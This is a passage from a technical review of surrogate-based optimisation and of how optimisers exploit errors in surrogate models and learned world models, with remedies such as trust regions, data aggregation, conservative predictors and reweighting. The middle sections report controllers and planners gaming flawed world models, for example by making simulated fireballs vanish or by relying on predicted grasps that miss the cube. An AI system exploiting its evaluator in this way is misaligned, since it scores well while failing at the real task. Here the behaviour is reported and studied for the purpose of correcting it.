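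Another protection is to seek several sizes of improvement at once. Jones set 27 targets, ranging from no improvement on the surface's minimum to a very large one, and found the point most likely to meet each. As the targets became more ambitious, the points moved from near the current best to regions with few measurements. He grouped the points and measured one from each group. On the function that had slowed expected improvement, this search got near the global minimum after ten measurements.

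It would still fail on the sine wave, where the model gives every improvement a probability of zero. For such cases, Jones assumed that the function reaches a target value at a particular point, refitted the correlation rates and the spread under that assumption, and checked how well the result agreed with the data. The assumed low value forces the fitted spread above zero, which makes a trough between two crests possible. When the target is unknown, the method has to try several, and on the function just mentioned it needed fifteen measurements instead of ten. It also requires far more computation.

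More recent work separates the effect of wrong predictions from that of wrong standard errors. *Model Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization and Bayesian Optimization* (Hao, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) compared a Gaussian process with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on seven noisy measurements of *x* sin *x*. The random forest's uncertainty estimates were low where its predictions were badly wrong and high where they were nearly right. Giving these estimates to the Gaussian process distorted the choice of the next point. The random forest still performed poorly when given the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates, because its own predictions were poor. Bayesian optimisation, the general name for searches guided by a probabilistic model, needs both sound predictions and sound uncertainty estimates.

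Hao and colleagues argue that evolutionary searches depend less on uncertainty estimates. When they took the best-predicted 20 of 100 points instead of the single best, the two models led to similar selections, because they only had to capture the rough shape of the function. They built an evolutionary method on this idea and compared it with three Bayesian optimisation packages and other evolutionary searches on 15 functions, with 500 measurements per run. However, one of the Bayesian packages, HEBO, did best on the 20-variable versions, with an average rank of 1.73 among nine methods. An ordinary Gaussian process copes badly when noise and variability differ across the space, so HEBO transforms the inputs and outputs to compensate. A Bayesian search can therefore still do well with 20 variables if its designers allow for the model's likely errors.

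The results for 50 variables are less informative on this point, because Hao and colleagues replaced the packages' Gaussian processes with random forests to save computing time. Data are also scarce with that many variables, since the rule of ten measurements per variable would use up the whole budget of 500 on the starting sample.

### Limiting the step

A trust region is a limit on how far the search may move from its current point before the next measurement. The search minimises the surrogate inside that limit, measures the true function at the point it finds, and compares the two improvements:

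*r* = actual improvement / predicted improvement.

The limit grows if *r* is high, which means the surrogate has predicted well, and shrinks if *r* is low. Jin and Sendhoff used recent errors to decide how often to measure, whereas a trust region uses them to limit how far the optimiser moves. KL penalties, which hold a language model near its earlier behaviour during training, have a similar purpose.

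Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues adapted the method to engineering surrogates in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*. They give 0.10 and 0.75 as typical thresholds for shrinking and enlarging the region. The table applies these thresholds to a predicted improvement of 10 and a step of the full permitted length, 1. Shrinking the region halves that permitted length, and enlarging it doubles the length.

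| Actual improvement | *r* | The step | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | Accept | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Accept | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Accept | 0.5 |
| −3 | −0.3 | Reject | 0.5 |

An actual improvement of 2 is a fifth of the prediction, yet with these thresholds the search accepts the step and keeps the same limit. If a more cautious user set the lower threshold at 0.25, for example, the limit would halve. Dakota, an engineering optimisation package from Sandia National Laboratories, lets the user set both thresholds.

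Shrinking the region helps only if the surrogate becomes reliable at short range. Alexandrov and colleagues therefore require the surrogate to match the true function's value and slope at the current point. The curve *x*² in the earlier example failed this requirement because it was level at 0, where the true function had a slope of −1. A quadratic that matches the function's value, slope and curvature at 0 is *x*² − *x*. With a limit of 0.5, the search moves to *x* = 0.5, where the predicted improvement is 0.25 and the actual improvement is 0.125. The ratio of actual to predicted improvement is 0.5, so the search accepts the step. A new quadratic fitted the same way at 0.5 has its minimum at 0.35, so the second step takes the search close to the true minimum at 1/3, whereas with the interpolating curve it was stuck at 0.

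Under these matching conditions, Alexandrov and colleagues show that the search approaches a stationary point, where the slope is zero, from any starting point. The true function must be smooth and bounded below, the surrogate's curvature must stay bounded, and each step must achieve a reasonable share of the improvement available on the surrogate. A stationary point need not be a minimum, and Vu, D’Ambrosio and colleagues note in *Surrogate-based methods for black-box optimization* (2016) that trust-region methods do not in general reach the global minimum. Trust regions thus offer a firmer guarantee than expected improvement, but only of approaching a stationary point.

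*A surrogate management framework using rigorous trust-regions steps* (2011) describes a trust-region algorithm that lets a surrogate or any rule of thumb propose points and still guarantees convergence to stationary points. Jones describes an earlier method by Booker and colleagues, who kept an existing search that tests a lattice of points around the current one and used a Gaussian process only to decide which to test first. A bad surrogate can waste measurements, but the search still tests the rest of the lattice before it stops for lack of improvement.

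### Without slopes, and with measurement error

Many simulations and nearly all physical experiments return a value but no slope, so the surrogate must infer the slope from nearby measurements. Chaudhry, Scheinberg and Sun (2026), in *Powell-Style Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization with Complexity Guarantees*, analyse trust regions for this case. They call a model "fully linear" if its error in the slope is at most a constant times the region's radius Δ, and its error in the value at most a constant times Δ². The predicted improvement shrinks only in proportion to Δ, so it exceeds the error in the value when the region is small enough. If the slope is 1 and the error is at most 5Δ², the error could be five times the predicted improvement at a radius of 1, but only a twentieth of it at 0.01.

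A step may then disappoint because the region is too large or because the measured points are badly placed. Three points almost in a line, for example, give hardly any information about the slope across that line. Chaudhry and colleagues shrink the region only if the model is already fully linear. Otherwise they keep the radius the same and improve the set of measured points. This serves the same purpose as Jones's extra measurements to the left and right, but it works in many dimensions and comes with a proof. It also directly addresses the failure of the simple loop, because some measurements are now taken only to improve the model.

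For models built from linear interpolation, the worst-case bound on the number of measurements grows with the square of the number of variables, so going from 10 variables to 100 multiplies the bound by 100. Restricting each step to a few directions, by searching in a randomly chosen subspace, reduces that increase to a factor of 10. Real searches may need far fewer measurements than either bound.

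Measurement error limits what the search can achieve. If each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.001, the difference between two of them may be wrong by up to 0.002. In the example with a slope of 1, that is a fifth of the predicted improvement at a radius of 0.01 and twice the predicted improvement at a radius of 0.001, where the ratio *r* is meaningless. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that their method can reduce the slope to any value above a threshold proportional to the square root of the largest measurement error. Making the measurements a hundred times more accurate therefore lowers that threshold only tenfold.

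## Policies trained in a simulator or learned world model

The searches described so far were for a single point, such as a wing shape or a list of coordinates, and the surrogate predicted its score directly. A policy is a rule that chooses an agent's actions from what it observes, and its score depends on everything that follows from those actions. The surrogate for a policy search is usually a simulator or a world model, a learned network that predicts the result of each action. The optimiser runs a policy in the surrogate step by step, adds up the rewards, adjusts the policy and runs it again.

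Policies give an optimiser more ways to exploit a surrogate. Each predicted step starts from the one before, so one wrong prediction can corrupt all the later ones. The policy's actions also determine which situations come up, and training can steer it towards situations that the model predicts too favourably. But a real trial of a policy yields more than a single score, because it records what happened after every action, and each of those steps can be used to correct the model.

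### A game learned from random play

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a controller entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. In the game, monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. To build the copy, they recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained two networks. The first learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. The second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the current frame's numbers, the action and a memory of earlier frames. The controller had only 1,088 parameters, which they tuned using CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that *WingBench* also used, for long survival in the copy.

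In early experiments, the controller sometimes found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all during a run. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually reaches situations unlike those in the training data, where the copy is wrong. The controller also received the second network's internal memory as an input, as if a player could read the game program's memory, and this made it easier to find movements that manipulated the copy.

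They made the simulation more random so that the controller would find it harder to exploit its errors. The second network predicts a range of possible next frames with a probability for each, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice among them is. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then ran each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the copy | Score in the real game | Exploitation gap |
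|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures fail both tests, with nearly perfect predicted scores and real scores slightly below random play. The lowest temperature, 0.10, is an odd case of exploitation, though, because the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any controller would have survived, so the optimiser had nothing useful to select for.

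The predicted and real scores agree most closely at a temperature of 1.30, but the controller trained at 1.15 does much better in the real game. At 1.15 the copy is harder than the real game, so it underrates the controller. Extra randomness probably helps because a trick that depends on an exact sequence of wrong predictions stops working when the predictions vary. Too much randomness makes the copy so difficult that the controller learns little. Scores in the copy fall as the temperature rises, so nobody could have identified the best temperature from them. Finding it took real games, which were used to choose among five versions of a fixed model without correcting any of them.

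Ha and Schmidhuber expected random play to be inadequate for harder tasks, because an agent can reach some parts of a complicated world only after learning how. For such tasks, they proposed repeatedly running the controller in the real environment, retraining the model on the resulting data, and retraining the controller in the model. They also suggested rewarding the controller for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, so that the new data would fill gaps. They ran only one iteration, which was enough for their simple tasks, so their experiments do not show whether further iterations would have removed the model errors that the controller exploited.

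### Grasps that miss the cube

Sommer and Schilling (2026) ran such a loop in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube and put it down at a goal position using only camera images. The benchmark's simulator stands in for the real world. The surrogates are two world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM, which predict a compressed code for the next image.

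The policy is a planner, a small network that improves a sequence of 25 actions in eight steps. At each step, the world model predicts where the current sequence would end, and a second network, the critic, estimates how many more actions the arm would need from there to reach the goal. The planner then alters the sequence, and its training favours alterations that lower the critic's estimate. The world model stays frozen during this training, so the planner trains against the same errors for thousands of steps.

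Sommer and Schilling looked at the episodes in which the planner failed. In some, the gripper missed the cube, but LeWorldModel had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A longer or better search could not have fixed this, because the plan was already good according to the model.

They therefore corrected the model with recordings of the trained planner running in the simulator. They mixed these recordings with the original expert data, giving the two equal weight, then trained the world model further on the mixture and retrained the planner. In each round they collected 1,800 episodes with the goal 25 steps away and 1,800 with the goal 100 steps away. Their summary describes the recordings as the planner's failures, but their detailed procedure includes every episode, successful or not. Keeping the successes seems wise, since a model trained only on missed grasps might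 learn that grasping never works.

The results are for goals 25 steps away.

| World model | Success, fixed model | Success, corrected model | Adjusted score, fixed | Adjusted score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

An arm that never moves succeeds in 56 per cent of these tasks, so Sommer and Schilling adjust the scores from the same runs by subtracting 56 from each success rate and dividing by the remaining 44 points. With or without this adjustment, correction removed about a third of the failures with LeWorldModel and more than half with PLDM.

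Correction therefore improved the solution, but the evidence is much stronger for PLDM than for LeWorldModel. Each success rate is the median of six training runs, all tested on the same 150 tasks. The gain with PLDM amounts to twelve tasks. The gain with LeWorldModel amounts to only three or four, which could be chance.

Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds of correction and reported whichever scored higher on a separate set of validation tasks. Using separate tasks keeps the choice from inflating the reported results. They used the first round for LeWorldModel (93.00 per cent, against 92.75 for the second) and the second for PLDM (90.33 per cent, against 83.25 for the first). They write that one iteration recovers much of the exploitation gap, but the gain they report for PLDM took two rounds.

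Sommer and Schilling did not measure the gap between the critic's estimates and real outcomes before and after correction. Their only evidence on the score test is that false predictions about missed grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel. The comparison also lacks a control with equal data. The corrected models learned from thousands of episodes that the fixed models never had, and more expert recordings might also have helped. The fixed-model planner had used many real trials too, but only for selection. To decide which version of the trained networks to keep, Sommer and Schilling ran 43,200 simulator episodes for each combination of task and model, twelve times as many as one round of correction collected.

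The planner did no worse than its competitors despite exploiting the model. A standard search that samples 9,000 plans for each decision, guided by the same kind of critic, succeeded in 80.0 per cent of tasks on the uncorrected LeWorldModel, compared with 92.7 per cent for the planner. The planner's actions already had to stay within 2.5 standard deviations of those in the demonstrations, which helps keep the model near its data, as a trust region does. Sommer and Schilling say that correction reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it, and they leave open when exploitation recurs.

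### Why the current policy should supply data

In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) had earlier proved a guarantee for this kind of loop that does not hold for a model fitted only once. They score policies by cost, so lower scores are better.

They start with the fixed model. An engineer samples situations and actions from an exploration distribution, such as recordings of an expert, and observes what happens next. The engineer then fits a model and computes a policy π̂ that does well in it. For any other policy π′, the true total costs *J* satisfy

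*J*(π̂) ≤ *J*(π′) + *ε*(control) + ½[*c*(π̂) + *c*(π′)] × *H* × *ε*(model).

Here *ε*(control) is the amount by which π′ beats π̂ inside the model, which is small if the engineer's optimiser is good. The model's average prediction error on the exploration data is *ε*(model), and *H* converts prediction errors into costs. The coverage factor *c*(π) is the largest ratio, across all pairs of situation and action, of how often the policy produces a pair to how often that pair appears in the exploration data.

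Suppose one situation makes up a thousandth of the exploration data and the model badly underestimates its cost. This mistake adds almost nothing to the average error, so the model looks accurate. But the optimiser finds a policy that spends a fifth of its time in that situation, which makes *c*(π̂) at least 200. If the exploration data cover a good policy well, *c*(π′) might be 2. The bound then multiplies the model's error by 101, the average of the two factors. Nobody can calculate *c*(π̂) beforehand, since the policy depends on the fitted model. Ross and Bagnell expect it to be large in practice, because the optimiser is drawn to places with little data and underestimated costs. They also construct examples in which the policy is as bad as the bound allows.

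Their remedy extends DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", a method they had helped develop for imitating experts. In every round, half the new samples come from the exploration distribution and half from running the current policy in the real system. The engineer refits the model to all the data so far and computes the next policy. If π̂ is now the best policy from any round,

*J*(π̂) ≤ *J*(π′) + *ε*(control) + *c*(π′) × *H* × [*ε*(class) + *ε*(regret)],

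where *ε*(control) is an average over the rounds. The term *ε*(class) is the lowest error that any model of the chosen type could achieve on the combined data, and *ε*(regret) is how far the fitted models fell short of that on average. The coverage factor of the learned policy has disappeared, so in the example the multiplier falls from 101 to 2. The situation that made up a thousandth of the data now accounts for about a tenth of the new samples, half of a fifth, and no model can have a low average error while getting it badly wrong.

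Both halves of the data are necessary, because samples from the current policy show where the model overrates that policy, while exploration samples show where it underrates a better one. This second kind of error, which may never show up in the current policy's own samples, stalled Jones's spline. Ross and Bagnell warn that if exploration data shrink to a small part of the total, the model can fit them poorly in exchange for a better fit to the current policy's data, and the loop can settle on a mediocre policy. Sommer and Schilling's equal mixture of expert and planner recordings similarly guards against this.

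### What the guarantee assumes

"Agnostic" in Ross and Bagnell's title means that the true system need not be among the models the engineer can fit. Some model in the class must still predict the combined data well. The cost function must be known and bounded, and the optimiser must find nearly the best policy in each fitted model, at least on average. The exploration distribution must cover the situations that a good policy would meet, because the guarantee is weak against any policy with a large *c*(π′).

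The refitting procedure must also be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Refitting to all the data has this property for many common types of model. The guarantee applies to the best policy found in any round, or to a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. It applies to the last policy only if the policies stop changing much. Finding the best policy therefore requires testing the candidates in the real system.

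When its other conditions hold, the loop either finds a good policy or collects data that no model in the class can fit. In the second case the fitting error stays high, so an engineer can see the problem and switch to a more flexible model. If the model is fitted only once, the engineer gets no such warning, because the model's error on the exploration data can be low even when the policy trained in it fails.

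The bound is a very loose forecast of performance. The conversion factor is *H* = *γR*/(1 − *γ*)², where *R* is the range of possible costs per step and *γ* is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of a cost with each step into the future. With *γ* = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, *H* is 9,900, while the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. Even with a coverage factor of 1, a model error of 0.01 allows an excess cost of 99, nearly the maximum possible total. The error must be nearer 0.0001 for the bound to be useful.

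The experiments are more encouraging. Ross and Bagnell taught a simulated helicopter to hover and to fly a "nose-in funnel", circling with its nose pointed at the centre. They compared the loop with fitting a model only to exploration data, using the same number of samples for each and averaging over 20 repetitions. The exploration data came from small disturbances around the desired path, an expert controller, or the expert with added noise.

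In each of two hovering tests, the model trained without current-policy data led to good control with only one of the three sources, while the loop eventually succeeded with all three. The loop also did well with all three in the funnel manoeuvre. One of the hovering tests delayed the controls by a step, which no model in the class could represent, but the loop still found a good policy. An earlier method, which used expert data in the first round and only current-policy data afterwards, improved for a while and then levelled off, which is consistent with the argument about exploration.

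The work on the cube lacked this equal-data comparison. The comparison is good evidence on the solution test, although the helicopter was simulated. Ross and Bagnell report the policies' true costs but not the costs the models predicted, so the size of any exploitation gap is unknown.

### Errors in ranking that remain

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a model could be good enough that no exploitation is possible. It defines exploitation by ranking: a model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

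*J*(model, π) > *J*(model, π′) but *J*(real, π′) > *J*(real, π),

where *J* is now a reward, so higher is better. A model that overrates every policy by the same amount is therefore not exploitable.

The paper proves that on large sets of policies nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies exactly as reality does, and cases where the model or reality scores every policy the same. The proof uses a geometric argument about small changes to a policy. If a change raises the predicted score and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it form an exploitable pair. The only way to rule out such changes is for the predicted and real scores to always rise and fall together, in which case they rank the policies the same way. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies does not guarantee that the model can't be exploited.

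No realistic number of corrections will make a model rank every pair of policies correctly, so some exploitable pairs will remain. A correction loop may not need to remove them all, because a wrongly ranked pair does no harm if the two policies are almost equally good, or if both are so poor that the optimiser never considers them. Ross and Bagnell's bound limits a more useful quantity, how far the chosen policy falls short. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also uses a relaxed definition with a tolerance, and derives a planning horizon within which a model meets it. A limit on the horizon makes sense because prediction errors accumulate over the steps of a plan.

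### Correcting a model without new trials

Running an unfinished policy to collect data can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of events generated by the world model and asking which is more physically realistic. Language model developers train reward models on similar comparisons, but here the answers are used to correct the world model's physics predictions.

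Suppose a maze model gives a probability of 0.6 to a player walking through a wall and 0.3 to the wall stopping the player. The method treats these as odds and predicts that a judge would choose the second event with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or 33 per cent. When the judge chooses that event, training shifts probability towards it. If the two values become 0.1 and 0.8, the predicted chance of the judge's answer rises to 89 per cent. The wording of the question matters, because a judge asked which player did better at the maze might well prefer the one who took the short cut through the wall, and that answer would reinforce the model's error.

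Most imagined events are already realistic, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues concentrated the questions where the three networks in their ensemble disagreed. They compared this with spreading the questions evenly, using 1,600 answers for each method. The table gives the percentage of one-step predictions that were correct in mazes of different sizes.

| Maze | Before correction | Questions spread evenly | Questions where networks disagree |
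|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In another experiment, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, evenly spread questions made the model's predictions worse than before, while targeted ones improved them.

These results provide little evidence about exploitation, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the accuracy of the models, not the performance of policies trained in them. In the largest maze, about one prediction in twenty was still wrong, and a single false gap in a wall is enough for a policy to find an impossible route. The judge was also a program with access to the true rules of each game, so it avoided mistakes that people would make. Even with this perfect judge, a model learned from scratch needed around a million answers to reach accuracy comparable to that of one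 trained on a thousand real transitions, so the method makes sense only where real trials are extremely expensive or impossible.

Choosing questions by where the three networks disagree would also miss any error they all share. Training pushes a policy towards any error that raises its predicted score, so running the policy in the real environment is a direct way to find such errors.

### Physical robots

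The experiments above used a simulator or a game in place of reality, so thousands of trials required little more than computing time. Far fewer trials are practical on a physical robot, and designers often optimise its movements entirely in simulation, then find that the movements work badly on the real machine.

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a way to use real trials without repairing the simulator. It adds a second surrogate, the "transferability function", which takes a description of a solution and returns a score predicting how well the simulation matches reality for that solution. Suppose a simulated robot covers two metres with a gait that slides on its knees and 1.5 metres with a stepping gait. If a similar sliding gait had done badly in a trial on the real robot, the function would give the sliding gait a low score, and the optimiser could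 favour the stepping gait.

Learning a transferability score resembles the small regression that corrected the wing surrogate in *WingBench*, since both methods leave the original model unchanged and learn about its errors. However, a predicted ratio can improve a wrong score, while a low transferability score mainly steers the optimiser away from a gait. Avoiding unreliable gaits protects the search from exploitation, but it can also exclude gaits that the simulator gets wrong and that would work on the robot. If the description of a gait also omits whatever makes the simulation fail, such as how much the gait relies on friction, a trial of one gait does little to help predict which others will fail.

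A four-legged robot built at Cornell University in 2006 corrected its model in a different way. It started without a model of how its parts were connected. After each physical action, a program fitted 15 candidate models of the body to the robot's sensor readings. The program then searched for the action for which the candidates' predictions differed most, and the robot performed it. After 16 actions, the program used the most accurate model to search for a way of walking forward.

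The engineers compared this with two procedures that also used 16 actions but chose them at random. One performed all 16 before fitting any models, and the other refitted after every action. In 30 runs of each procedure, choosing actions by disagreement produced a correct body plan more often than either random procedure, and its models were more accurate on average. But refitting after every random action was no better than performing all the actions first, so the loop helped only because its results determined what to measure next.

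For the walking tests, the engineers used the model from the repetition whose candidates agreed best, a choice that drew on 480 physical actions across the 30 repetitions. They searched for a gait 30 times on this model and ran all 30 results on the robot. Unlike random movements, the gaits moved the robot forward, although the distances differed somewhat from the predictions. The model stayed fixed during this final search, and the engineers did not use the distance errors to refit it. When they removed part of a leg, the program resumed testing and refitting from the old model, detected the shorter limb and found a new gait that compensated for it.

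## Designing molecules and proteins from past data and from new experiments

Testing a new protein takes days, because a laboratory has to make its gene, grow cells that produce the protein and run the reaction of interest. Chemists and biologists therefore often start from existing measurements. They can fit a predictor to these data and use it unchanged to search for new designs. Without new measurements, they can also make its predictions more conservative, or refit it with more weight on the data that resemble the designs under consideration. Or they can make and measure some of the proposed designs and refit the predictor, for as many rounds as time and money allow.

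### Fitting a predictor once

*Design-Bench* contains eight tasks for searches on a fixed dataset, including the design of DNA sequences, drug-like molecules, superconductors and robot bodies. Each method proposes 128 designs, and its result is the best true score among them. One method that Trabucco and colleagues tried, gradient ascent, trains a neural network on the data, starts from the best measured designs and changes them in 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the prediction fastest.

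Gradient ascent is very good at finding a network's errors. Usable designs occupy a tiny part of the design space, and most directions lead out of it. Outside that part, there are no data to constrain the predictions, so they rise by accident in some directions, and gradient ascent follows those directions. Researchers fool image classifiers similarly, by calculating small changes to the pixels that raise the score of a wrong label.

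Searching with a fixed predictor does sometimes work. On a task with DNA sequences eight bases long, gradient ascent scored 0.977, compared with 0.439 for the best sequence in the data. The data contained about half of all possible sequences, so most of the others probably closely resembled a sequence in the data. But on a task to design the body of a four-legged robot, gradient ascent scored only 0.293, compared with 0.565 for the best body in the data.

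Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, compared predicted and true scores on a superconductor task. The aim was to design materials with a high critical temperature, below which a material conducts electricity without resistance. A model fitted to 21,263 known materials supplied the true scores, and the predictor was trained on simulated materials resembling the worst 80 per cent of them. When CMA-ES searched using this predictor, the top fifth of its designs by predicted temperature had a median true critical temperature of 42 kelvins, while the root mean squared error of their predictions was 27,493 kelvins. Since these designs had the highest predictions, nearly all of that error must be overestimation. Almost none of them beat the best material in the training data, so the search failed both the score test and the solution test.

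Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, linked a similar failure to a gap in the data. They scored molecules with a formula that rewards repelling water and penalises rings. Only 6.7 per cent of the molecules in the data had a ring. The predictor's error was 4.6 over the whole dataset, 16.5 for molecules with at least one ring and 25.5 for those with two or more. Bayesian optimisation on this fixed predictor proposed a molecule with two rings. Over ten runs, the true score of its first choice averaged −52.5, while the best molecule in the data scored 11.3.

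When Yao and colleagues instead evaluated the search's top 128 candidates and kept the best, the average rose to 135.3 without refitting the predictor. A fixed model can therefore pass both tests if enough candidates are measured, even if the top-ranked one is terrible.

### Making the predictor cautious

A conservative model is trained to give low predictions to the designs that a search would otherwise exploit. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, repeat these steps throughout training:

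1. Take measured designs from the data and change each one in 50 small steps, so that the network's current prediction rises.
2. Lower the predictions at the points where these climbs end.
3. Raise the predictions at the measured designs, so that the network does not simply lower all its predictions.
4. Fit the measured scores as usual.

Training combines the last three steps by minimising

½ × average of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² + *α* × [average *f* at the ends of the climbs − average *f* at the measured designs],

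where *f* is the prediction and *y* the measured score. The climbs start afresh on the changed network each time, so they keep turning up whatever overrated designs remain. With too small an *α* the penalty has no effect, and with too large an *α* the search cannot leave the data.

Trabucco and colleagues adjust *α* automatically. They scale the scores to a common range and limit how far the average prediction at the ends of the climbs may exceed the average at the measured designs. The limit is 0.5 for designs described by continuous numbers. If the two averages are 3 and 0, for example, *α* increases until the first falls to 0.5. The final search starts from the best measured design and takes 50 steps, as in training, so it stays within the region where the penalty applied.

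They prove, under several assumptions, that the model does not overestimate the designs this search reaches near the data, so the exploitation gap there would be zero or negative. But the penalty does not depend on whether a particular unmeasured design is good, so it lowers the prediction for a real improvement as well as for a false optimum. It also distorts the predictions for measured designs. If the network could set each prediction separately, the formula would be smallest with every measured design rated *α* above its measured score. The predictions may still rank designs usefully, but they are not suitable to report as estimates of the designs' scores.

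These are *Design-Bench* results for gradient ascent on an ordinary and on a conservative predictor.

| Task | Best in the data | Ordinary predictor | Conservative predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, eight bases | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Drug-like molecule | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |

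Caution helped on the three tasks where the ordinary predictor led to designs worse than those in the data. On the superconductor task, where the ordinary predictor worked, caution removed much of the improvement. The "true" scores for the superconductors and the drug-like molecules come from a random forest, which is also a fitted model with its own errors.

A conservative model can also fail badly. Yao and colleagues tried one on the two-variable Branin function, negated so that higher is better. The selected point scored −3,099 on average, against −13 for the best point in the data. The function never falls below about −308 in the range they give for the task, so the search had apparently left that range.

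Their own method leaves the predictor unchanged and penalises the search for proposing designs that look less typical of the data than the average measured design. A second network, trained to tell proposed designs from measured ones, judges how typical each design is. On the molecule task, when only one molecule could be tested, the penalty raised the average score from −52.5 to 21.3. It apparently gave no benefit when 128 could be tested, as the penalised search reached 122.1 and the unpenalised one 135.3.

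### Refitting without new measurements

In a method they call "autofocusing", Fannjiang and Listgarten refit the predictor as the search moves, using only the data they already have. The search keeps a probability distribution over designs and shifts it towards those with high predictions. After each shift, they weight every measured design by the probability that the search would now propose it, divided by its probability under the original data distribution. They then refit the predictor so that errors on heavily weighted designs count for more.

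Fitting a straight line to a curve shows what such refitting can repair. Suppose the true score is *x*(4 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 2, and the search may go anywhere from 0 to 4. Measurements at 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0, 3, 4 and 3. With equal weights, the best-fitting line is 1 + *x*, so the search goes to *x* = 4, where the predicted score is 5 and the true score is 0. Refitting shifts the weight to the measurements at 2 and 3 as the search moves right. With nearly all the weight there, the line is close to 6 − *x*, which slopes downwards and turns the search back. The original measurements already showed the score falling between 2 and 3, but the equally weighted line missed it.

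If the only measurements are at 0 and 1, the fitted line is 3*x*, which predicts 12 at *x* = 4. Reweighting the measurements cannot change this, because the line passes through both points whatever their weights. Adding a real measurement at *x* = 4 and refitting to all three points with equal weights lowers the prediction there to about 0.5.

Reweighting also reduces the effective amount of data. Fannjiang and Listgarten measure this with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is a design's weight. If 10 designs out of 1,000 have a weight of 50 and the rest have 0.5, the effective sample size is about 39. The refitted predictor is then more focused on the relevant designs but much more sensitive to noise in a few measurements. In their superconductor experiments, they raised each weight to the power 0.2. In this example, that would increase the effective sample size to about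 979 but cut the ten designs' share of the total weight from about half to 2.5 per cent.

They ran six search methods on the superconductor task, testing each with a fixed predictor and with a refitted one. All figures are in kelvins and describe the top-rated fifth of the designs.

| Search method | Median true score, fixed | Median true score, refitted | Prediction error, fixed | Prediction error, refitted |
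|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 51.5 | 76.4 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| Design by adaptive sampling | 57.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 | 71.4 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Feedback method | 49.2 | 64.2 | 17.5 | 11.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 | 67.0 | 148.3 | 29.4 |
| CMA-ES | 42.1 | 50.2 | 27,493 | 9,500 |

The designs improved with all six methods, and the predictions improved with all but reward-weighted regression, whose predictor became less accurate. With CMA-ES, the refitted predictions were still wrong by thousands of kelvins. Even in the best case, only 4.4 per cent of the top-rated designs beat the best measurement in the training data. Fannjiang and Listgarten also say it is unclear how to estimate the gap between predicted and true performance in their method, so someone without new measurements could not tell which row of the table applied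 to them.

Refitting may not help as much in other settings. In a one-dimensional test, it helped most when the data were of moderate quality, and helped little when they were very noisy or lay far from the best design. In *Design-Bench*, conditioning by adaptive sampling scored lower with refitting than without it on six of the eight tasks, including the superconductor task, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

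### Where a predictor has to be accurate

Many more offline methods have appeared since then. Kim and colleagues, who call exploitation "objective hacking", divide them into methods that build more robust predictors and methods that train a generative model to propose good designs directly. They list realistic benchmarks and reliable uncertainty estimates among the open problems.

All such methods have a theoretical limit. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that some problems are easy to predict from data, and easy to optimise when true values are available, yet impossible to optimise from old data alone. One is maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible, such as clinic sites that together serve the most people. If the true coverage of any selection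 can be checked, repeatedly adding the site that increases coverage most achieves at least 63 per cent of the maximum. A model can also learn from examples to predict the coverage of nearly all selections well. But no method can guarantee any fixed share of the maximum from a reasonable number of examples alone, because the examples may not determine the coverage of the few selections that matter most.

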